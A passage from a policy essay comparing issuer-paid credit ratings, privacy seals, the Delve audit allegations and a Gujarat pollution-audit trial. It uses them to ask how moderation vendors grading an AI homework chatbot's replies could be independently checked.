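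Contracts come closer to rules of this kind. In 2023 Microsoft extended its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, to those using OpenAI's models on Azure. They had to use certain safeguards to qualify, including content filters, so a customer could have had a reason to keep a filter on even if it never caught anything. But the promise covers copyright claims, so it wouldn't help the homework company if a student sued over a cruel reply that the filter had graded "low".

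Insurance could also create demand for a grade without any law. In 1901 several insurance companies set up Underwriters Laboratories to test appliances for hazards, and by the early 1920s manufacturers were designing products to earn its label. Partnoy notes that liability protection later became another reason to want the label. If an insurer offered the homework company a discount for using any vendor on an approved list, the company would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Because the insurer would pay the claims, it would have a reason to remove lenient vendors from the list, but this incentive would cover only harms that led to a claim.

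## Private ratings at United States life insurers, 2018 to 2026

Rating agencies show private letter ratings only to the borrower or a small group of investors, but American life insurers get the same capital relief from them as from public ratings. Private letter ratings resemble moderation grades more closely than other credit ratings do, because the company that uses the grade often pays for it and outsiders can't check it.

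### From a letter to a capital charge

Three smaller agencies, KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones, issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use. KBRA (2026) says it uses the same methods and scales for private and public ratings. It says the only difference is that it posts public ratings on its website and sends private ones through an online data room to the "engaging entity", the party that hired it.

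The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can grade an insurer's bonds itself, but it normally doesn't analyse a bond that already has a rating from an agency the NAIC accepts, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). It converts the rating into one of the twenty steps on its own scale, and the step determines the capital charge. On $100 million of bonds, the charge is $160,000 for AAA and $1.02 million for A-. It is about $1.5 million for BBB, according to *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Royal Gazette, and $3.15 million for BB+, according to Drexler and Polacek. If an agency rates $100 million of bonds BBB when they deserve BB+, the insurer's capital charge is therefore about $1.65 million lower.

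The NAIC gradually asked for more evidence. From the end of 2019, insurers had to prove that newer bonds had the private ratings they reported. From 2022, they also had to file a report explaining each rating, although there was no penalty for missing reports in the first two years. An insurer that can't produce the report now has to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a charge of 23.8%.

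Some of these reports explained very little. The NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force* (2025) describes one that was a single short paragraph with no numbers. In it, the rating agency said it had considered economic scenarios for various countries, but did not name the countries or explain how the scenarios affected the rating. The NAIC responded in August 2025 by requiring reports to contain real analysis, though it noted that most already did.

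It is less clear who pays for the ratings. Drexler and Polacek describe them as disclosed only to the investor that pays, but KBRA's standard disclaimer lists issuers and underwriters of debt among its sources of income, so issuers probably pay for some private ratings. Who pays matters less here than in most bond markets, because an insurer that needs capital relief wants the same lenient grade as the borrower, while buyers in those other markets want the issuer's agency to be strict.

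### Growth and the 2021 capital reform

Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, rising from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, as reported by Institutional Investor. Some insurers rely on such ratings much more than average. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* puts the share at 36% for Everlake, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, and 24% for Athene, owned by Apollo. But MassMutual, which has no such owner, is also at 24%, and says its private investments have consistently done better than public alternatives.

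Users of private ratings say they want to keep sensitive borrower information confidential, while critics say these users want lenient grades. Drexler and Polacek tested these explanations using the NAIC's switch from six bond classes to twenty, which raised capital charges more for some insurers than for others. If confidentiality were the only motive, the size of an insurer's increase should not have affected its use of private ratings.

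The researchers calculated the increase in each insurer's average capital charge from the bonds it held at the end of 2017, so that later purchases couldn't affect the measure. They call insurers with larger increases "losers" and those with smaller increases "winners". Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, the losers were already buying more privately rated bonds than the winners in 2018, and the difference peaked in 2021. That year, an extra percentage point on an insurer's average capital charge was associated with an extra 11 percentage points of its assets in privately rated bonds.

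The charge rose by 0.37 points for the hardest-hit tenth of large insurers and by 0.17 points for the least affected tenth. That difference of 0.2 points implies a gap of about two percentage points in their privately rated share of assets. The gap is sizeable, since privately rated bonds made up only 8% of the industry's general assets even in 2025. It is good evidence that capital relief was one motive, though confidentiality may have been another.

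Gschossmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the bonds that insurers held at the end of 2020. The shift was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare. The reform appeared to lead the most affected insurers to hold safer bonds, but about half of this improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

But the reform explains only part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 the reform had created $33.3 billion of extra demand for bonds that were both privately sold and privately rated, or about 8% of all privately rated bonds that life insurers held. Their method compares more affected insurers with less affected ones, so it would miss any response that all insurers shared.

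Drexler and Polacek find that the difference between winners and losers had vanished by 2025, and suggest that stricter NAIC rules had made lenient ratings harder to get. But Gschossmann and colleagues find that the difference was still growing at the end of 2024. The industry's total holdings of privately rated bonds were still rising in 2025, so if the difference did vanish, the winners probably caught up with the losers.

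### The same borrower with two ratings

Privately rated bonds come from riskier borrowers on average, so a simple comparison of public and private ratings is weak evidence of whether private ratings are more lenient. Gschossmann and colleagues instead compared bonds that the same borrower had outstanding in the same year, adjusting for differences such as collateral and maturity. The capital charge was about 1.9 percentage points lower for the privately rated bonds. When they followed individual bonds that switched between public and private ratings, the charge was about 1.8 points lower when the bond was privately rated.

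A borrower might get a private rating for its safer bonds, which would justify the lower charge. Investors would then accept lower interest on those bonds. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in interest between a borrower's two kinds of bonds, which suggests that investors saw similar risk in both. But the estimate is imprecise, so the privately rated bonds may still have been somewhat safer.

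Gschossmann and colleagues calculate that insurers would need $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion more capital if they lost this advantage on every privately rated bond. That estimate is probably too high. A difference of 1.9 points is larger than the gap between the charges for AAA and BBB, so weaker borrowers must account for much of it. For them, a single notch can change the charge by more than a point. The saving on a bond rated A is likely to be much smaller.

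### Default risk and illiquidity

Drexler and Polacek studied what investors earned on privately rated bonds and how often the bonds failed. Among newly bought bonds, those with private ratings had spreads over government debt that were 1.26 percentage points higher than those of similar bonds with the same public rating. On $100 million of bonds, that is an extra $1.26 million a year.

The average extra spread varied widely by type of bond. It was 222 basis points for ordinary bonds sold to the public but only 59 for ordinary bonds sold privately, which made up about half of the privately rated bonds in the sample. For privately sold securities backed by pools of assets, it was 16 basis points and not statistically significant.

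Investors may demand a higher spread because they expect more defaults or because a bond is illiquid, meaning its owner would have to cut the price to sell it quickly. A credit rating is supposed to measure only the risk of default, so two bonds that are equally likely to repay should get the same grade even if one is harder to sell and has a higher spread. If the full 126 basis points reflected hidden default risk, private ratings would have been about three notches too high.

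To measure default risk separately, Drexler and Polacek followed bonds that insurers had bought between 2020 and 2024 and counted those that fell into the NAIC's lowest class, equivalent to a rating of CC or below. These are the results before any adjustment:

| Rating when bought | Private rating: defaults per year | Public rating: defaults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% (34 bonds) | 0.09% (53 bonds) |
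| Below investment grade | 0.80% (30 bonds) | 0.87% (119 bonds) |

After adjusting for the bonds' other features, Drexler and Polacek found that the default rate over the whole period was 0.5 percentage points higher for privately rated bonds. They equate this to one rating notch, but the result is significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. In the safer half of their sample, divided at BBB+, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches, and the evidence was stronger. They call this half investment grade, although it leaves out many bonds near the bottom of that category. They found no difference among the riskier bonds.

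How many notches a rise in the default rate equals depends on the starting grade. Companies that S&P rates BBB have a three-year default rate of 0.51%, so adding 0.5 percentage points brings them close to the 1.17% for BBB-, one notch lower. Companies rated A have a rate of 0.19%, so the same increase would put them between BBB and BBB-, more than three notches lower.

The count may also miss some defaults among privately rated bonds. A bond's NAIC class normally comes from its rating, so an agency that is slow to downgrade a failing borrower keeps the borrower's bond out of the lowest class. The true difference could therefore be larger.

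To measure illiquidity, Drexler and Polacek studied insurers' bond sales. If the industry sold its entire holding of a bond, the spread would widen by 36 basis points more for a privately rated bond than for a publicly rated one. Adding a fixed difference of 11 points, which was not statistically significant on its own, brings this to 47. One notch of default risk around BBB adds 57 basis points, so default risk and illiquidity together account for roughly 104 of the 126.

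However, Drexler and Polacek acknowledge that private ratings may have caused some of the illiquidity they measured. A buyer who can't see a rating, or doesn't trust it, will offer less for the bond.

When the researchers compared bonds with the same spread instead of the same rating, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Market prices had already reflected the extra risk, but the ratings had not. The insurers were therefore being paid for that risk, and the lenient grades mainly lowered the capital that regulators required them to hold against it. This is the most important result for judging user-pays because it suggests that the ratings' users were not the ones misled.

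### The Columbia study and its critics

Li, Oh and Ricciardi measured failure differently, by whether an insurer had recorded an impairment, which means writing down a bond because the insurer no longer expects to recover its full cost. Impairments were about twice as common among privately rated bonds as among publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. According to The Royal Gazette, the researchers concluded that private ratings were two to three notches too high, so a private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB+ or BB.

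They also followed bonds that the NAIC's own staff had graded and that later received a private rating. The private rating was higher than the staff's grade more than four times as often as it was lower. The researchers estimated that life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the performance of public ones.

KBRA replied in a paper by three of its senior staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), with seven main objections. KBRA has an interest in the matter because private ratings are an important part of its business, but several of the objections have merit.

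First, an impairment is an accounting decision and differs from a default. An insurer can write down a bond that later repays in full, or delay writing down one that won't. Second, the study counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of several million, and losses of any size were rare, so it provides limited evidence about how much money insurers will lose. But insurers record impairments themselves, so a lenient agency can't directly hide them. Drexler and Polacek's default figures, published three months after KBRA's reply, also point to inflated ratings overall.

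KBRA's third and fourth objections concern the size of the inflation. Li, Oh and Ricciardi inferred the two-notch difference from impairment rates rather than observing it directly. They then applied it to every privately rated bond, although KBRA says the strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the total. This is a serious problem for the capital estimate. The stronger results below investment grade also conflict with Drexler and Polacek, who found inflated ratings among safer bonds and none among riskier ones. Both studies rest on small numbers of failures in fairly good years, so neither is strong evidence of which private ratings are inflated most.

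The fifth objection is to the study's claim that analysts at the agencies most active in private ratings have less experience and education. KBRA points out that the researchers didn't connect these differences to the quality of the ratings, and that the large agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before 2008. The sixth is that the data don't identify which agency issued each rating, so one lenient agency could make the whole group look lenient. Morningstar DBRS made the same complaint and said the study contained "egregious errors". The seventh is that the study's explanation, a lack of market discipline, relies heavily on a very small sample of bonds with two ratings.

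The objection about individual agencies is fair, and the agencies could help answer it. KBRA says its annual study combines public and private ratings and shows that they are stable. But stable ratings can still be wrong, and an agency that avoids downgrading its clients' bonds will have very stable ratings. Comparing later defaults among each agency's publicly and privately rated bonds would be more informative, and outsiders could check the results.

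KBRA also argues that the capital shortfall is small. It puts the study's figure at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of life insurers' capital. Adding that amount to the requirement would lower the ratio of the industry's capital to its regulatory minimum from 868% to 830%. KBRA is right that this doesn't suggest an industry close to collapse. However, an industry average is a poor guide to the few insurers with the most privately rated bonds. At the end of 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds by face value, according to Gschossmann and colleagues.

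*Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (Powell and Morris, 2026), a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, tests whether insurers with more private credit are financially weaker or more likely to become insolvent. It defines private credit as privately sold debt that insurers classify as direct loans, plus privately rated securities backed by assets other than mortgages. This definition leaves out many ordinary corporate bonds with private ratings. An insurer's solvency also doesn't show that its bonds are rated accurately, because an insurer with plenty of spare capital can remain solvent even if the ratings are inflated.

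### The finding that the NAIC withdrew

The NAIC had made a smaller comparison, of 109 securities that its staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (May 2024) reported that NAIC analysts had warned that insurers could end up with too little capital. The Financial Times describes the comparison as one with public ratings, but ThinkAdvisor and The Royal Gazette both say it was with the NAIC's own grades.

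In May 2025, after the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report "to undergo further editorial work". By June 2026 it had not published a new version. The withdrawal doesn't show that the figure was wrong, but there is good reason for caution because these 109 securities were probably not typical. An insurer has most to gain from a private rating when it thinks the NAIC has graded a security too harshly, and some of the NAIC's grades may have been too strict. The Columbia study's comparison of bonds that moved from NAIC grades to private ratings has the same weakness.

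The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that when Fitch cited the withdrawn figure in a warning about private ratings, KBRA, a competing agency, accused Fitch of trying to gain market share. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information.

### Can regulators challenge a private rating?

In 2024 the NAIC adopted a rule that lets its staff challenge a bond rating they consider unreasonable. They can compare the bond with similar bonds rated by other agencies, analyse it themselves, or check whether its yield is unusually high for its grade. The yield check could be especially useful, because market prices reflected the extra default risk.

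Sources disagree about whether the NAIC can override ratings yet. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* says that the NAIC gained this power in January 2026 and can use it when a rating differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. KBRA said in June 2026 that the January implementation "has been delayed".

The NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force Dec. 10, 2025, Minutes* (2025) largely resolve the conflict. They confirm that the authority would take effect on 1 January 2026, but say that the necessary computer systems and data security agreements were not ready. The legal power therefore took effect before the process for using it was in place. "Override" is too strong a word for what NAIC staff can do, because state regulators make the final decision on whether a rating still counts. None of these accounts mentions a rating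 that the regulators have removed.

The NAIC is separately working on a way to vet the agencies themselves, and might eventually bar those with persistent problems. In August 2025 it asked eight agencies for their rating histories by November, but by 10 December it had received one complete response. It published a draft plan in May 2026, but the group in charge sent it back for revision in August, according to the NAIC's *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Under the draft, agencies that the NAIC already accepts would keep that status provisionally for 36 months after the plan takes effect.

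### When the user wants a lenient grade

The comparison of Moody's and S&P in the 1970s suggested that agencies are stricter when investors pay. Drexler and Polacek explain why insurers can have the opposite effect. The investors in earlier studies used ratings to decide what to buy. An insurer may already know from the price that a bond is risky, and need the rating only to satisfy its regulator. It would then learn nothing new from a more accurate rating, which could increase its capital requirement.

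An insurer has some reason to want accurate ratings, since it loses money when a bond defaults. But its owners earn the higher interest in good years and can use the capital that a lenient rating frees, while policyholders share the risk if the insurer fails. Having users pay for ratings therefore protects accuracy only when the user needs the information more than it needs a favourable grade.

The homework company needs the information and has little reason to want lenient grades, as long as it can set its own cut-off.

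Suppose that a school's contract forbids the company to show any reply that its vendor grades above "low". Vendor A would grade 300 of every 10,000 replies above "low", and vendor B only 100. The company reads the replies on which they disagree and finds that A is usually right. Hiring A would force it to block 200 more replies, because raising its own cut-off would break the contract. If it hires B instead, it can show those replies and truthfully tell the school that it has kept to the agreement. Like an insurer buying a high-yield bond with a generous private rating, the company knows about the extra risk and benefits from a grade that understates it.

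The contract gives the company this incentive by referring to the vendor's grade and letting the company choose the vendor. The school could reduce the incentive by choosing the vendor itself, or by making the company pay for harm regardless of the grade. It could also have someone else regrade a random sample of the replies the vendor graded "low". Regrading would cost much less than analysing a bond again, but the school would need permission to read students' messages and a secure way to receive them. The NAIC's experience suggests that the school should arrange both before relying on a right to challenge the grades.

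A chat reply also has no market price that the school could use to tell when its grade is too generous. The closest substitutes are users' complaints and other vendors' grades of the same replies, and the company is likely to have both while the school has neither.

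## Certifiers paid by the firms they check: TRUSTe, Delve and a trial in Gujarat

A school that can't check a vendor's grades may ask the homework company for a certificate instead, such as a privacy seal or a security report. The company then chooses and pays the certifier, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. The certifier usually loses a fee if it refuses an applicant, and it may never learn that an applicant it approved was bad.

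### TRUSTe's privacy seals

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe issued the best-known privacy seal for websites. A site could display the seal if it paid up to $7,999 a year and met TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared about half a million of the most visited sites:

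| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it.

Part of the difference could come from the kind of site that buys a seal. A shop with forms and downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of text does. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

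TRUSTe disputed the findings, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. That criticism is partly fair, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But SiteAdvisor tested all sites in the same way, so harsh tests alone don't explain why sites with seals did worse. TRUSTe added that an accreditation programme would instead "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which more or less concedes the leniency that Edelman was criticising.

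A lenient seal attracts dishonest firms because they have the most to gain from it. Suppose a seal costs $5,000. It would bring $1,000 in extra sales to an honest shop that customers already trust, and $20,000 to an obscure dishonest one. If the certifier approves everyone, only the dishonest shop applies, which economists call adverse selection. If the certifier charges every applicant the $5,000 and rejects nine out of ten dishonest shops, a dishonest shop can expect to gain only $2,000 in sales, less than the fee, so it has no reason to apply.

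Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for such a seal because visitors were slow to learn to ignore it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid government regulation of online privacy, and their reputation made the seal valuable to later applicants. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The 2006 figure covers TRUSTe's whole list, including members outside the most visited sites. Edelman had no tests from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited them.

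TRUSTe also did little to remove bad members. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

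A competing seal, BBBOnLine's, required members to have a good record of handling complaints with their local Better Business Bureau. Only three of 287 member sites (1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter checks, but so few sites are weak evidence. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members did somewhat worse than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. The programme also stayed small, with 631 certificates issued and a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones.

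### Delve and LiteLLM

TRUSTe was lenient, but it made its own decisions. In March 2026, an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, of writing auditors' conclusions for them.

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security measures after examining them. Large customers often ask for one before they buy software. Professional rules require the accountants to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions, because customers have little reason to trust a report that the company or its software supplier can write.

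DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the auditors simply signed them. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. More than 99% of Delve's customers had supposedly used one of two audit firms over the previous six months. If that is right, those firms depended on Delve for business much as rating agencies depended on a few large banks.

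Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). AIChief reports that Delve said it supplies templates rather than evidence, and that customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms. Delve attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

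Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, then removed it from its directory. Inc. reported that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced that they were moving to competitors. These departures show a loss of confidence, but they don't prove the central accusation, and no finding by a court, regulator or accounting body appears in press coverage from March and April 2026. The auditors' working papers could settle much of the argument by showing whether the auditors had run any tests of their own.

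DeepDelver also admits that their own employer, a Delve customer, adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. By DeepDelver's account, the employer also closed deals using a Delve web page that listed security measures it had never put in place. DeepDelver is anonymous and may exaggerate, but has little reason to invent misconduct by their own employer. A company in this position wants the certificate more than it wants to be checked, like an insurer that needs a private rating only for its regulator.

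Many AI deployers use LiteLLM, a gateway (software for sending requests to hundreds of language models through one interface). Its maker had used Delve for its security certifications, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public library where programmers download Python software. These versions could steal passwords and other secrets from the computers that installed them.

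LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner the company used when preparing new versions, and says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) gives times that add up to almost three hours. The breach did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation.

LiteLLM dropped Delve after the breach, TechCrunch reported in *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new certificates through a competitor of Delve and was looking for independent auditors. No published account supports the conclusion that a bad audit led to the breach, though the timing may suggest it. A careful auditor could easily have approved a company that used a popular security scanner. The breach is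 therefore little evidence about the quality of Delve's audits, and a year without a breach would not have shown that they were sound.

### Environmental audits in Gujarat

It is hard to know what a certifier paid in a different way would have reported about the firms TRUSTe and Delve checked. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat compared reports on factory pollution from certifiers paid in different ways.

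In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. The regulator could ban them for false reports, and plants that broke pollution limits risked losing their electricity.

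In practice, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Independence rules for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if the company being evaluated still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the price.

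Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
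|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineers measured 20% of the readings again |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited a more heavily polluting class of plant, so they had plenty of experience and never competed with the auditors they were checking.

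In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants still under the old system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

### False reports and pollution

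Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, the results at the end of the second year were approximately as follows:

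| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For particulates, 39% of the readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

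In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The result therefore doesn't depend on better auditors having volunteered for the new system. The same firms were evidently able to measure pollution properly but did so less often when the plant was paying.

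About 30% of the plants in each group filed no report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that did not file, the drop in reported compliance barely changed.

A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure, the oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

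The size of the overall reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 0.5% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

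The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the very dirty ones, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the electricity. Fewer than 10% were when the pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

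Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't separate their effects. Separating them would have required a different group of plants for each change, such as one with only random assignment and another with only repeat checks. The researchers judged that 473 plants were too few for so many groups.

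The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would attract business despite the repeat checks. Random assignment removes that advantage, but a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and the higher fee would not stop an auditor from keeping the money and inventing the readings. Repeat checks make both kinds of cheating riskier. Testing one change at a time might show that each did very little, even though the full set worked.

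When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. Nothing similar happened under the old system. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect separate from the rest of the new system, but they note that it wasn't part of the random design. More audit firms also joined the new system that year, so some of the jump could come from a change in who was reporting.

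Surprise checks may have helped too. Near the end of the trial, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if other plants they audited had recently had a surprise check, presumably because they realised that someone might check these plants as well. Higher income alone is a poor explanation, since an audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was visiting.

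### Random assignment for moderation vendors

A plant's auditor visits three times a year, but a moderation vendor grades every reply as the chatbot writes it. If a central body assigned the homework company a new vendor each year, the company would have to rebuild its software around the new vendor's categories and scales, and might easily reverse a setting by accident. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would mean fewer rebuilds, but a bad child-safety filter would also stay in place longer.

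It would be easier to let the company choose its live filter and assign a second vendor at random to grade a sample of the same replies. The second vendor would report to the school. Its grades wouldn't affect how the chatbot ran, and the company couldn't replace it for being strict. It might still go easy on a company it hoped to win as a customer. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar temptation, since many of them also sold audits to plants under the old system. They became much more truthful anyway, but their work was subject to repeat checks.

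Someone also needs the authority to make the assignment. In Gujarat, the pollution regulator had that authority under a court order. A single school has little power over a national supplier, but a large school district or a group of districts could require the second vendor in its contracts.

### Who would pay into the pool

The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source. Schools could pay, or companies could contribute according to how many replies their chatbots write. Company funding doesn't harm independence if the company can't withhold it or decide who receives it.

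A certifier's fee must cover the cost of doing the checks properly. In Gujarat, the old price was so low that an honest auditor would have lost money on many plants. A moderation vendor paid too little for a second opinion could use a cheap classifier where the contract called for a human reader, and the report would look the same. A flat fee per sample would also cover the work better for some companies than for others, because homework help in six languages takes more work to grade than arithmetic in one.

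### Who could run the repeat checks

Gujarat's engineering colleges had the skill to do the checks and no stake in the results. University researchers come closest to that combination, and they have already audited several moderation vendors. A public testing institute could also do the checks. A rival vendor would have the skill but might want its competitor to look bad, and a large AI developer might itself sell moderation. Another AI model could check many more replies than people could, but it may miss the same veiled insults that the vendor misses.

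The checkers should draw their sample from real replies after the vendor has graded them. If they sent in test texts, the vendor might recognise the account or the style and grade those texts more carefully. In Gujarat, an auditor had to submit a reading without knowing whether anyone would measure it again.

The checkers could read fewer than 20% of the replies. Suppose 0.5% of the replies that a vendor grades "low" are really harmful. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the checkers would need about 4,800 replies, whether the chatbot writes a hundred thousand a month or ten million. Reading them would take 40 hours at 30 seconds each. Getting permission and secure access to students' messages would be harder than reading them.

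Replies are easier to check than pollution in one way, since a text doesn't change between readings. But the engineers could measure pollution with the same instruments as the auditors, while two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is cruel. The checkers would therefore need written definitions and at least two readers for each reply. If the readers disagree with each other on 10% of replies, a vendor that disagrees with them on 12% is doing quite well.

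### What accuracy pay should reward

Mandel objects that randomly assigned raters gain nothing from careful work. Gujarat's repeat checks and bonuses address that objection, at least where someone can measure the truth within a couple of weeks, but they would help less with rating a ten-year bond.

The Gujarat formula would need changing for moderation because it averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the engineers', so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. A moderation vendor could score perfectly on this formula by wrongly flagging as many replies as it missed. The pool should count the two errors separately and decide in advance how much each matters. If it penalised only missed harm, a vendor could earn the full bonus by grading everything "high".

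Vendors would also learn what the checkers tend to flag and adjust their classifiers to match. That is useful if the checkers' judgments are good, but it would spread any blind spot they had to every vendor in the scheme. Rotating the checkers would help, and would also make it harder for a vendor to befriend them. Duflo and colleagues raise that risk about their own checkers, whom they observed for only two years.

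More accurate grades may do little for students if nothing happens to a company with bad ones. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants just over the limit mostly carried on as before. A school that wants fewer cruel replies from the homework company has to be willing to cancel the contract, or at least withhold some of the payment.

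## Proposals to give outside AI assessors legal weight

A school can cancel its contract with the homework company but has no power over the developer whose model writes the replies. Lawmakers could regulate both. Bills from 2025 and 2026 would have outside organisations assess AI systems, and some would attach legal consequences to the results.

### California's independent verification organisations

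Many of these bills call the assessor an independent verification organisation. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, uses the term for an AI auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognition and the procedures for withdrawing it (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It does not require developers or deployers to hire an assessor.

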